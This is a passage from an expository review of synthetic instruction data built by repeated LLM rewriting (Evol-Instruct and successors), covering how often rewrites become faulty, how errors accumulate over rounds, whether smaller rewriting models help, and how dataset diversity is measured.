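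The UTU Team found that faulty examples remained even after removing every response that did not meet the stated requirements. One instruction asked for the lyrics of a Chinese pop song, with the whole response in German, although the song has no official German version. The response model made up some German lines and added that they were not the exact words. Another instruction asked for a very short answer in four sections. A model can produce something that fits either request, so a faulty instruction does not always lead to an apology or a question in the response.

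Contradictions may also be common. Shen, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, had experts label 2,147 mathematics questions written by language models. Of the 848 flawed questions, 300 contained contradictory conditions, the most common flaw. Only 115 lacked information needed for the answer, the flaw most likely to prompt a request for details.

The same rules can remove good examples. A short, apologetic refusal is the right response to a harmful request, but WizardLM's filter would discard it along with the instruction. LIMA, by comparison, deliberately included 13 refusals. The rules could also remove a short letter of apology, which would probably contain "sorry", or a good email to a customer, which might contain "please provide". When a request is unclear, asking a question is often the best response, yet Auto Evol-Instruct counts it as a sign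 of failure. The student model is then trained on few examples of asking for clarification.

This also limits what a measured failure rate means. Zeng and colleagues calculate it as

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{r} F(r)$$

where $D$ is a set of test instructions, $r$ is the response to each rewritten instruction, and $F(r)$ is 1 if the response matches one of the failure rules and 0 if it does not. With their usual 50 test instructions, a single failure changes the rate by two percentage points. Suppose that a share $d$ of the rewrites is defective, that the response model objects in recognisable words to a share $c$ of those, and that the rules wrongly flag a share $a$ of the sound ones. The expected rate is then

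$$\lambda = dc + (1-d)a$$

If $a$ is zero, a rate of 5 percent could mean that 5 percent of the rewrites are defective and the model flags all of them, or that 20 percent are defective and it flags a quarter of them. A response model that more often guesses at an answer instead of flagging the defect will therefore make the rewriting look better.

### How often does rewriting fail?

None of these studies publishes a good failure rate for general instructions like WizardLM's. Xu and colleagues do not report how many rewrites their filter removed, and the earlier estimate of about one in twenty, based on their round totals, covers only the failures the filter caught. Zeng and colleagues give examples of failures, but their results tables show benchmark scores rather than failure rates.

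Human audits from 2026 give clearer figures, but they cover mathematics and logic, where code can check part of the work. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to develop new families of logic puzzles from existing ones. Each family consists of a program that generates puzzles, code that checks the answers, and a template for the wording. Reviewers examined 100 randomly chosen families and found 85 usable, 7 of them with minor issues. The main fault that the automatic checks missed was a mismatch between wording and code. The model had changed the description of a well-known problem but kept the old algorithm, so the "correct" answer was the answer to a different question.

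In *Code2Math*, human annotators found 126 of 127 audited problems valid. This is much better than 85 out of 100, but the audit was designed to test an LLM judge and may not represent everything the agents wrote. The agents could also test their ideas with code, whereas Evol-Instruct relies on a prompt alone.

In preliminary work, Shen and colleagues observed that fewer than 30 percent of the questions that general-purpose models such as GPT-4o produced without such checks were incorrect. The share in their labelled set is higher, at 39.5 percent, because they selected questions that a model had marked as flawed. The questions were new ones based on existing mathematics problems, without several rounds of rewriting.

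Some other figures resemble failure rates but measure something else:

- *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) reports that 37 of 1,000 simple questions failed to develop into research tasks. A failure here meant that the software broke down, the plan of steps had the wrong structure, or the process had not settled after 100 rounds. A task could pass all of these tests and still make no sense.
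- The UTU Team kept fewer than 10 percent of its generated pairs. Its filters also removed wrong answers, responses of the wrong length and sexual or violent content, so the other 90 percent were not all failed rewrites.
- Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *SEDI-INSTRUCT*, estimate that Self-Instruct discards about 58 percent of what it generates. It does so mainly because new instructions are too similar to ones it already has, and many of those are probably sound.

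*MathDebugger* (2025) also contains many faulty questions, some with missing conditions, contradictions or unrealistic situations. To test error detection, the paper prompted models to make these errors, so the data set cannot show how often they occur naturally.

### What a faulty instruction does in training

A faulty instruction harms the student model through the response paired with it. If the response model uses the $3 price for chicken without comment, the student learns to give a confident total when prices conflict. If it invents a list of animals to classify, the student learns to make up missing information.

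Shen and colleagues argue that a flawed question cannot have a correct answer, which is true of any answer that accepts the question as written. But a response that points out the flaw would be useful training data. Filters that look for apologies and requests for information tend to remove these responses and keep the confident guesses.

Better responses can make up for some of the faults in the data. Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, text-davinci-003, rewrite the outputs of their Self-Instruct data while leaving the instructions and inputs unchanged. GPT-3 did 10 percent better in human evaluation after training on the new outputs, even though roughly 8 percent of the instructions presumably still lacked a valid task.

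Sound instructions can also have bad answers, which would remain even if every failed rewrite were removed. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), an LLM judge found clearly false claims in 11 of 40 synthetic training answers. The sample is small and nobody verified the judge's decisions, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

WizardLM improved despite faulty rewrites. When Xu and colleagues trained a separate student model on the data from each round, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from the seed instructions to the fourth round. The benefit of harder instructions evidently outweighed the harm from faulty ones, at least on those tests. The size of that harm is unknown because the researchers did not compare students trained with and without the failed rewrites from the same round.

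## Why is the outcome of unguided rewriting so uncertain?

Evol-Instruct can turn "1+1=?" into a cubic equation with a definite answer or into a request for an impossible proof. Li and colleagues attribute this "high uncertainty" to the short list of operations, the random choice among them and the lack of control over direction. Their account is plausible, but it concerns how widely the results vary, and most published measurements are averages, which don't show that variation.

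### Rewriting as a random walk

A random walk is a series of random steps, each of which starts where the last one ended. Unguided rewriting has the same structure, because each round works on the text that the previous round produced. Let $q_0$ be the quality of a seed instruction, meaning here its usefulness for training, and let $s_t$ be the change in quality in round $t$. After $n$ rounds, the quality is

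$$q_n = q_0 + s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n$$

If each round of rewriting changes an instruction's quality by an independent random amount with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, an instruction that starts at quality $q_0$ has expected quality $q_0 + n\mu$ after $n$ rounds, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The standard deviation after four rounds is twice that after one, whether the average rises or falls. The average quality of a set of instructions can therefore rise in every round while the gap between the best and worst instructions widens.

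Four features of Evol-Instruct make it resemble such a walk:

- It picks operations without regard to the instruction.
- A fault that the filter misses carries over into later rounds.
- It has no rule for stopping when an instruction is good enough.
- The rewriting model chooses its words partly at random.

The choice of operations alone creates a lot of variation. Choosing one of six operations in each of four rounds gives $6^4 = 1{,}296$ equally likely sequences. Only $6 \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = 360$ use four different operations, and the other 72 percent repeat at least one. A repeat can be useful, since a mathematics problem may well benefit from two rounds of added reasoning. But the procedure is just as likely to repeat an operation that does not suit the instruction.

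The draws also affect how much harder an instruction becomes. If every rewrite passes the filter, 48 percent of seeds go through four deepening operations, 39 percent through three and 13 percent through two or fewer. More than half the seeds are therefore assigned "create a new instruction" at least once, after which the text no longer builds on the original task.

### How unnoticed faults add up

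Suppose that in each round, a share $p$ of the sound instructions picks up a fault that the filter misses, and that no later round repairs it. The share of faulty instructions after $n$ rounds is then

$$d_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If we assume for illustration that $p$ is 10 percent, the faulty share is 10 percent after one round, 19 after two, 27 after three and 34 after four.

The figure of 34 percent applies only to the last round. WizardLM's training set also includes the seeds and the earlier rounds, so if the seeds are sound and each round contributes equally, about 18 percent of the whole set is faulty. "Create a new instruction" can also remove an old fault by discarding the text that contains it. If a replacement is no more likely to be faulty than any other rewrite, the share follows

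$$d_{n+1} = p + \tfrac{5}{6}(1-p)\,d_n$$

and reaches 27 percent after four rounds instead of 34.

Failures that the filter catches do not accumulate in this way, because Xu and colleagues put the old instruction back in the pool, so the seed only loses a round of rewriting. If the filter rejects one rewrite in twenty, as the size of the final data set suggests, about 19 percent of seeds get fewer than four successful rewrites. This makes difficulty vary somewhat more but does not damage the text.

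Merging the rounds into one training set also limits the harm from having no stopping rule. If the third or fourth round spoils a good instruction, the merged set still contains the version from round two, so stopping late adds bad examples without removing good ones. The harm would be greater if the model were trained only on the final round.

### Uncertain results and uncertain words

"Uncertainty" can refer to the quality of the finished instructions or to the model's choice of the next token. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable tokens.

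The two kinds of uncertainty can come apart. A model may hesitate between "calculate" and "work out" when both are fine, or it may insert a contradiction with great confidence. If $Q$ is the quality of a finished instruction, $x$ the seed and $a$ the sequence of operations, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid x, a)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Q \mid x, a]\big)$$

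The expected variance, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Q \mid x, a)]$, comes from the different texts the model could write for the same seed $x$ and sequence of operations $a$. The variance of the expectation comes from differences between seeds and between sequences of operations. Greedy decoding removes the variation among texts, but it does not make an unsuitable operation suit the instruction.

Zeng and colleagues set the temperature of their rewriting model to 0. If they also did so for the 200 arithmetic problems described earlier, random word choice cannot explain the contradictions and missing questions in those rewrites.

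In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rewrote a set of coding instructions at six temperatures from 0 to 0.9 and trained a 3-billion-parameter student on each version. For each of the two rewriting models they used, the student's HumanEval score varied across temperatures by at most six problems out of 164. Temperature therefore had little effect on the value of the data set as a whole, though individual instructions may still have varied a lot.

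### Has anyone measured the spread?

A direct measure of the uncertainty that Li and colleagues describe would require rewriting the same seed many times, scoring each result and reporting how much the scores vary. Their paper reports only averages. On their trained scorers, 1,000 Evol-Instruct instructions averaged 3.82 for quality and 2.52 for complexity, compared with 3.58 and 1.40 for the seeds.

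The average quality score went up, which does not fit well with the claim that random rewriting leads to low-quality instructions. But these averages could equally reflect a small improvement in nearly every instruction, or large improvements in most and serious damage to the rest. The students' results are ambiguous in the same way. On AlpacaEval, training on the randomly rewritten instructions instead of the seeds raised the score by less than one point for three base models and left Mistral's unchanged.

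"High uncertainty" is a reasonable inference from how the procedure works, but none of these four studies has measured it. Xu and colleagues report average difficulty and average benchmark scores for each round, and Zeng and colleagues report benchmark scores. Hui and colleagues come closest to measuring the spread of outcomes, by showing the share of each round's instructions at each of five difficulty levels. But that distribution mixes differences between the seeds with differences that the rewriting introduced, and it measures difficulty, not quality.

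### What happens in each round

Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and five human annotators rate the difficulty of 600 instructions from 1 to 10.

| Rater | Alpaca seeds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.00 | 5.48 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 7.08 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 4.68 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| Humans | 3.15 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.82 |

All three raters scored every round harder than the one before, but more than 60 percent of the total increase came in the first round. The simple random walk, in which every step has the same average size, does not describe this well. The later increases may be smaller because raters avoid the top of a ten-point scale, or because a model asked to make a text "a bit harder" has less to add when the text is already demanding.

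The students' average scores kept rising through the fourth round, so WizardLM shows no sign that four rounds were too many. But an average over nine benchmarks can hide a decline on one of them, and small differences may be noise. The same WizardLM model averaged 57.9, 58.2 and 59.0 at three points in the last half-epoch of training (an epoch is one pass through the data).

Hui and colleagues rewrote three instruction sets over three rounds and found a decline in the third. The sets were Alpaca for general instructions, the GSM8K training problems for mathematics and Code Alpaca for programming. They rewrote each set once with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and once with the 70-billion-parameter version. A separate model, Qwen-2.5-72B, wrote the responses to both sets of rewrites and rated the difficulty of the instructions from 0 to 100.

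The table gives results for one student, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The IFEval column gives the percentage of prompts on which the student met every requirement under strict checking. MBPP is a set of short Python problems.

| Data | Difficulty of the Alpaca set | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 27.6 | 23.1 | 53.7 | 25.0 | 28.6 |
| 70B rewriter, round 1 | 52.9 | 33.8 | 63.0 | 43.9 | 36.2 |
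| 70B rewriter, round 2 | 68.2 | 32.5 | 64.6 | 42.1 | 36.6 |
| 70B rewriter, round 3 | 75.7 | 35.1 | 64.8 | 43.3 | 37.2 |
| 8B rewriter, round 1 | 66.4 | 35.5 | 63.4 | 48.2 | 37.6 |
| 8B rewriter, round 2 | 77.6 | 36.8 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 39.4 |
| 8B rewriter, round 3 | 82.4 | 33.1 | 65.9 | 44.5 | 40.8 |

With the 8B rewriter, the third round lowered the IFEval score by 3.7 points and the HumanEval score by seven problems out of 164. Hui and colleagues describe this as a significant drop in instruction following and code generation. Only HumanEval supports the claim about code, since the MBPP score rose. Both mathematics scores also rose. Even the lower scores were far above those from the seeds, though part of that lead may come from the responses rather than the rewriting, unless the researchers also had Qwen write new responses to the seeds.

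Hui and colleagues blame instructions that had become too complex and hard to understand. Qwen rated nearly 70 percent of the third-round Alpaca rewrites "very hard", the top category. However, a model may well give that rating to impossible questions as well as demanding ones. The researchers did not count the failed rewrites, and they describe no filter to remove them.

Difficulty alone does not predict the scores in the table. The 70B model's second round and the 8B model's first round have similar difficulty ratings on Alpaca, 68.2 and 66.4, but their IFEval scores are 32.5 and 35.5. The 70B model's results also fell in the second round and recovered in the third, when the instructions were even harder. Some of this variation is probably noise.

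To make the comparison fair, Hui and colleagues applied the operations to every instruction in a fixed order instead of drawing them at random. The 8B model's third round was still worse than its second on two tests, so rewriting without a stopping rule can go too far even when the order of operations is fixed.

Zeng and colleagues tested their Auto Evol-Instruct method by adding the second and third rounds of rewritten problems to the first, rather than comparing the rounds separately. GSM8K scores rose steadily with each addition, but the training set also grew, so the gain cannot be credited to the later rounds' difficulty. Their first round alone produced better results than the first two rounds of ordinary Evol-Instruct combined, which suggests that how a model rewrites can matter more than how many times it does so.

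### When a model keeps rewriting its own text

Other researchers have studied repeated rewriting with tasks that should preserve meaning, so any change in meaning is an error. In Evol-Instruct, the model is supposed to change the text, which makes unwanted changes harder to identify.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After ten round trips through Thai, the text said that a bus had been fined, and pounds had become dollars. After 100, it said that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that had caused an explosion. Each version differs fairly little from an earlier one, and no step compares the text with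 the original.

The researchers also asked models to rephrase 30 news articles 100 times while preserving the full meaning. The wording quickly moved away from the original, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the end.

Temperature mattered much more in a chain of translations between English and French than in Hui and colleagues' experiment. At a temperature near 0, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. More restrictive prompts also reduced the loss. These results support the random-walk account, since smaller random steps led to less drift. However, the chain ran for 100 rounds, far more than the three or four that instruction rewriting normally uses.

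In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) used more recent models to paraphrase sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports five times in a row, a more realistic number of rounds. An LLM judge then compared how certain the original and the paraphrase sounded. Replacing "may be caused by" with "is caused by", for example, makes a claim sound more certain than its author intended.

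With Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 percent of the medical sentences sounded more certain after one round of rewriting, and 40 percent did after five. The formula for unnoticed faults predicts 67 percent after five rounds, assuming each round independently affects 20 percent of the sentences still intact. The errors therefore accumulated, but more slowly than predicted. The scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round and little after that.

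The judge is an imperfect measure. Its ratings correlated moderately with the human consensus, at 0.47, though the average human annotator's correlated at only 0.34. Even so, the pattern suggests that the 34 percent in the earlier example may be too high for some kinds of fault, because the sentences most likely to change change early.

Belem and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence sound more certain as less certain. Greedy decoding increased the share of distorted sentences by 9 to 20 percent, mostly by adding certainty. This study and the one on translation chains measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A low temperature reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a bias already present in the model's most probable wording.

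*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that successive paraphrases tend to converge on stable cycles, in which the model returns to the same few versions instead of exploring an open-ended range of wordings as a random walk might. This probably applies less to Evol-Instruct, where most rounds add new material and the text cannot easily return to an earlier form. A model might still fall back on the same few types of constraint, and then the instructions would vary less than one would expect from 1,296 possible sequences of operations.

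### Does a stronger rewriting model help?

The main experiment by Hui and colleagues suggests that using the strongest available model for rewriting is not the best choice, even though a stronger model should make fewer mistakes. They rewrote the three seed sets for one round with a small and a large model from each of two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2. Qwen-2.5-72B wrote all the responses, so the choice of rewriting model affected them only through the instructions. They then trained six base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average score of these six models on each test. The problems in MATH are harder than those in GSM8K.

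| Test | Llama 8B rewriter | Llama 70B rewriter | Qwen 7B rewriter | Qwen 72B rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 36.6 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 34.8 |
| GSM8K | 57.0 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.7 |
| MATH | 9.8 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| HumanEval | 43.0 | 40.0 | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| MBPP | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.5 | 30.2 |

The smaller rewriting model gave the better average on every test in both families. It also gave the higher score in 48 of 60 comparisons of individual students on individual tests. The margins are mostly small, and much of the difference on MBPP comes from one student, Mistral, which scored 19.6 after training on the 8B Llama's rewrites and 6.0 after training on the 70B model's. Without Mistral, the averages for the two Llama rewriters are practically equal, at 37.3 and 37.2.

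Hui and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen 2.5 students from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and with Llama-3.1-70B writing the responses. The smaller rewriter again did better on most tests, although the two smallest students followed instructions slightly worse after training on its data. The larger rewriter's GSM8K scores appear to include a copying error, because they are identical for the 3B and 7B students (76.12) and for the 14B and 32B students (87.79).

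The researchers explain the result using the models' next-token probabilities. At each position in the rewritten text, they recorded the probability of the most likely token, which tended to be higher for the 70B Llama than for the 8B one. They argue that the larger model follows the rewriting prompt more closely and is "overconfident", so it produces a narrower range of instructions, while the smaller model chooses from a wider range of tokens and produces more complex and varied instructions.

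Their own temperature test does not fit this explanation well. A higher temperature spreads a model's choices more widely, so it should have improved the 70B model's rewrites. But the student scored lowest on both HumanEval and MBPP when trained on rewrites generated at 0.9, the highest setting. The differences were small, and the test used only one student and one type of data, but it gives no sign that the larger model needed more randomness.

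The smaller model may simply have made the instructions harder in a single round. One of the paper's examples starts with a 20-word problem in which Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes. The 70B model added about 20 words, roughly the limit in the prompt, and its version has a clear answer. The 8B model added about 60 words, giving Weng a 15 percent bonus "for every hour" worked at a weekend and another 5 percent for finishing on schedule. It is unclear whether 50 minutes count towards the hourly bonus or whether she finished on time. Depending on the assumptions, she earned $10, $10.50, $11.50 or about $12.08.

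Hui and colleagues present this rewrite as an example of how the small model writes more complex instructions, but it also fails as a rewrite because it lacks information needed for the answer. The same tendency to ignore limits can therefore produce both harder instructions and faulty ones. This would fit the results by round, in which the 8B model led for two rounds and then lost its lead on IFEval.

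The 8B model's data is not consistently better than the 70B model's when the two are similarly difficult. On the GSM8K seeds, the 8B model's first round and the 70B model's second round have difficulty ratings of 48.9 and 47.1. The student scored 63.4 on GSM8K and 11.4 on MATH with the 8B model's data, compared with 64.6 and 10.0 with the 70B model's. In mathematics, the small model's advantage may be mainly that it reaches a given difficulty in fewer rounds. On IFEval, its data kept a three-point lead at similar difficulty, so difficulty cannot fully explain the advantage.

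Zeng and colleagues found the opposite for Auto Evol-Instruct. When they rewrote the GSM8K training problems with GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5, the student model's score rose from 64.4 to 70.7. But they name no separate response model, and their check for failures has the rewriting model answer its own rewrites, so GPT-4 seems to have written the solutions as well as the problems. Better solutions could explain some or all of the gain.

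With ordinary Evol-Instruct, the same change of model raised the score only from 61.4 to 63.2. If GPT-4 helped only by writing better solutions, it should have helped both methods about equally, unless good solutions matter more for harder problems. GPT-4 may also have made better use of Auto Evol-Instruct's prompt, which requires the model to plan its own changes. But general strength was not decisive, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave a score of 73.7 when it took over both rewriting the instructions and improving the prompt.

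WizardLM's results are similarly hard to interpret because Evol-Instruct uses the same model to rewrite the instructions and answer them. When Xu and colleagues replaced ChatGPT in that role with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the student's average score fell from 58.96 to 56.27. The fall could come from worse instructions, worse responses or both.

One of Hui and colleagues' experiments helps to separate the two. They gave the 8B and 70B Llama models the starting prompt from Auto Evol-Instruct, without the stage that improves it, and again had Qwen-2.5-72B write the responses. The three student models scored higher with the 8B model's data in 14 of 15 comparisons, so with the same response model, the smaller rewriter did better with this type of prompt too. The result may not hold for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, or with a prompt optimised for each model.

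More recently, Belem and colleagues compared how faithfully models of different sizes rewrite a text, though not how useful the result is for training. When rewriting scientific findings as news, the smallest Claude model altered the certainty of 75 percent of sentences and the largest altered 56 percent. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the figures were 44 percent for the smallest model and 46 percent for the largest. On medical paraphrases, the middle-sized of the three GPT-5.4 models was the most faithful, altering 11 percent of sentences, compared with 26 percent for the smallest and 19 percent for the largest.

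## Does rewriting make a data set more varied?

Rewriting adds some variety to instruction data, but much less than the growth in size suggests. WizardLM's four rounds of rewriting turned 52,000 seed instructions into about 250,000, roughly five for each seed. If those five differ only in their details, they give the student model more examples of the same tasks but no new tasks.

### Why a set can grow without covering more

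None of Evol-Instruct's six operations requires the model to move into a subject the seeds don't cover. Even "create a new instruction" stays in the original's domain.

Rewriting with only a few prompts can also make the text repetitive. With six prompts and 52,000 seeds, each prompt runs about 35,000 times over four rounds. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, warn that handwritten prompts can lead to "templated and repetitive outputs". *FineInstructions* (2026), by contrast, reports generating about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million templates, with no template accounting for more than 0.09 percent of the instructions.

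Using a single model for all the rewriting can limit a data set's variety. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied comments that 35 language models wrote on YouTube videos. When several models answered identical prompts, two texts by the same model tended to be more alike than texts by different models. Comments are not instructions, but Evol-Instruct uses one model to rewrite every instruction, so the subjects and phrasings that model produces most often can spread through the whole set. *DS$^2$-Instruct* (2026) checks for such repetition by counting verb-noun pairs, such as "solve" and "equation", and treats concentration on a few common pairs as a sign of reduced diversity.

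### A poor set of good instructions

A data set might contain 1,000 arithmetic problems, 100 rewritten from each of ten seeds. Every problem is clear and solvable and has a correct answer, so a judge that rates them one at a time gives them all full marks. But 100 of them are the problem about Natalia's clips with different names, items and numbers, and each is solved by halving a number and adding. The student model practises only ten procedures, 100 times each. Replacing most of the problems with other kinds would probably teach it more, even if the average rating fell a little.

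Rating instructions one at a time cannot reveal this fault, because it lies in how the instructions relate to each other. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an older distinction between three components of diversity. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the items are spread over them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. The 1,000 problems have perfect balance but low variety, with only ten categories, and low disparity, because all ten are arithmetic.

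### What the measures count and what they miss

The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct topic and skill labels, or tags, that a language model assigns to the instructions. This count doesn't reflect balance, since a tag adds one whether it applies to nine instructions or 900. If two instructions have the same tags, the second adds nothing to the count, whether it is a near-copy of the first or a quite different problem. Synonyms inflate the count, so Du and colleagues merged tags such as "math calculation" and "mathematical calculation" and dropped any that occurred fewer than 100 times. That left 21,378 tags for a pool of about 7 million examples.

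Tags can also describe a single instruction, and Li and colleagues use "diversity" to mean the number of intentions in one instruction. A request to translate a poem, count its syllables and suggest a title has three intentions. By that measure, a set of 1,000 copies of this request would score higher than 1,000 one-part requests on 1,000 different subjects, even though the copies have no variety.

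Most other measures use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. If $d(x_i, x_j)$ is the distance between two of the $n$ texts, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is

$$D_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j \neq i} d(x_i, x_j)$$

This measure detects near-copies well, but it uses only each instruction's nearest neighbour. A set of 500 different instructions that each appear twice therefore scores zero, the same as a set of 1,000 copies of one instruction.

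Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that takes in the whole set. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all pairs of texts, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The result is an effective number of distinct items, which ranges from 1 if all the texts are identical to $n$ if they have nothing in common. For the 1,000 arithmetic problems, if two problems from the same seed have a similarity of 0.8 and two from different seeds have a similarity of 0, the Vendi score is about 41. The mean distance over all pairs, a more popular measure, is much less sensitive to this repetition. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the mean is 0.92, compared with 1 for 1,000 unrelated problems,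 because most pairs come from different seeds.

The Vendi score does not measure the quality of the texts, so 1,000 unrelated pieces of nonsense would get the maximum. Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a measure of quality.

NovelSum, from Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, adds up how much each example differs from the others and gives its closest neighbours the most weight. With the settings that they chose,

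$$\mathrm{NovelSum} = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{r_{ij}} \, \sqrt{\sigma_j} \; d(x_i, x_j)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is 1 if $x_j$ is the nearest neighbour of $x_i$, 2 if it is the next nearest, and so on. The density $\sigma_j$ is high if $x_j$ has close neighbours in the pool from which the examples were drawn. Yang and colleagues included it because mathematics and code fill small, crowded regions in which similar-looking examples can still teach different things. The drawback is that near-copies also make a region crowded, so a pool full of redundant rewrites would increase the weight of trivial differences.

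Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures, though not NovelSum. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in which only one of three properties (variety, balance or disparity) increased, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. No measure was reliable for all three. Averaged over the three properties, the rank correlation was 0.88 for the best measure, a graph-based one, 0.82 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against using the mean distance over all pairs. The results also depended on the embedding model, so a diversity score is hard to interpret unless that model is named.

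### Is rewritten data more varied than its seeds?

Yang and colleagues computed NovelSum for random samples of 10,000 examples from several data sets, once with LLaMA-3-8B embeddings and once with Qwen-2.5-7B embeddings. The data sets included ShareGPT, which consists of conversations that users shared online, and Dolly, which employees of a software company wrote.

| Data set | NovelSum, LLaMA embeddings | NovelSum, Qwen embeddings |
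|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 0.628 | 0.392 |
| WizardLM | 0.591 | 0.349 |
| Alpaca | 0.572 | 0.336 |
| Dolly | 0.500 | 0.320 |

WizardLM's rewritten data scored only 3 to 4 percent higher than Alpaca, the source of its seeds, and remained below the real conversations. Dolly, which was written by people, came last, so human authorship alone did not guarantee variety. The comparison used 10,000 examples from each data set, so it does not measure the variety of the full data sets.

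Tag counts suggest a larger gain. Zeng and colleagues tagged 100 instructions from each of nine data sets, covering three domains, and compared the counts with the scores of student models trained on the data. They define diversity as the average number of unique tags "for each data" and complexity as the average number of tags. The wording is ambiguous, but the figures make most sense if diversity is the number of distinct tags in the whole sample divided by 100.

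| Domain | Measure | Seeds | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Diversity | 1.39 | 1.69 | 2.20 |
| | Complexity | 4.82 | 4.90 | 5.54 |
| | GSM8K score | 56.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Chat | Diversity | 2.16 | 3.15 | 3.19 |
| | Complexity | 2.70 | 3.63 | 3.89 |
| | MT-Bench score | 5.95 | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Code | Diversity | 1.95 | 2.37 | 3.05 |
| | Complexity | 4.06 | 4.55 | 5.18 |
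| | HumanEval score | 57.9 | 61.0 | 64.0 |

On this reading, ordinary Evol-Instruct raised the number of distinct tags by 22 percent in both mathematics and code, and by 46 percent in chat. Part of that increase comes from each instruction having more tags, which gives more chances for a new tag to appear.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that more diverse and complex data produces a better student model. The table is weak evidence for this because it compares only three methods in each domain, and two unrelated rankings of three items agree one time in six. Diversity and complexity also rank the methods in the same order in every domain, so the table cannot separate their effects. In chat, diversity barely changed between Evol-Instruct and Auto Evol-Instruct (3.15 and 3.19), yet the MT-Bench score rose by 0.40, slightly more than it had risen from the seeds to Evol-Instruct. Most of that gain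 must have come from something other than the variety of tags.

### Does variety improve the student?

A better test would change the variety of the data while keeping its size and origin the same. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with synthetic versions of the GSM8K training problems. The researchers made seven sets of about equal size from different numbers of seed problems. The narrowest set used 0.1 percent of the training problems (seven seeds with 999 rewrites each), and the broadest used 10 percent (nearly 750 seeds with nine rewrites each). GPT-4.1 wrote the problems and GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions.

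They then compared each set with a reference set that contained one rewrite of every training problem. Let $g$ be the average distance from a text in the set to the nearest text in the reference. Let $w$ be the smallest average distance if the texts must instead be spread evenly over the entire reference, and let $\kappa$ be the average distance between two reference texts. The two scores are

$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-g/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(w-g)/\kappa}$$

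A thousand versions of Natalia's problem would have high fidelity, because each is close to something in the reference, but low diversity, because most would have to move far to cover the other problems.

Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, solved more of the GSM8K test problems after training on more diverse sets. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.973 with diversity and −0.670 with fidelity, though the latter was not statistically significant. A 3-billion-parameter model also did better with more seeds, but its accuracy fell less when there were few.

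This is the clearest evidence in favour of variety, but it has limits. Any measure that rises with the number of seeds would correlate strongly with accuracy here, so the result is better evidence for the value of seeds than for this particular measure. The researchers tested one set at each level, and they added the seeds to each set, so the broader sets also contained more of the original problems. WizardLM's data is less prone to this narrowness because about one in five of its instructions is a seed, twice the share in the broadest of the seven sets.

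Yang and colleagues studied general instructions. They built 53 sets of 10,000 examples, trained LLaMA-3-8B on each, and compared each set's diversity with the trained model's combined score on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. They repeated this on a smaller scale with Qwen-2.5-7B. The table gives the average of two correlation coefficients.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
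| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Mean distance over all pairs (cosine) | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |

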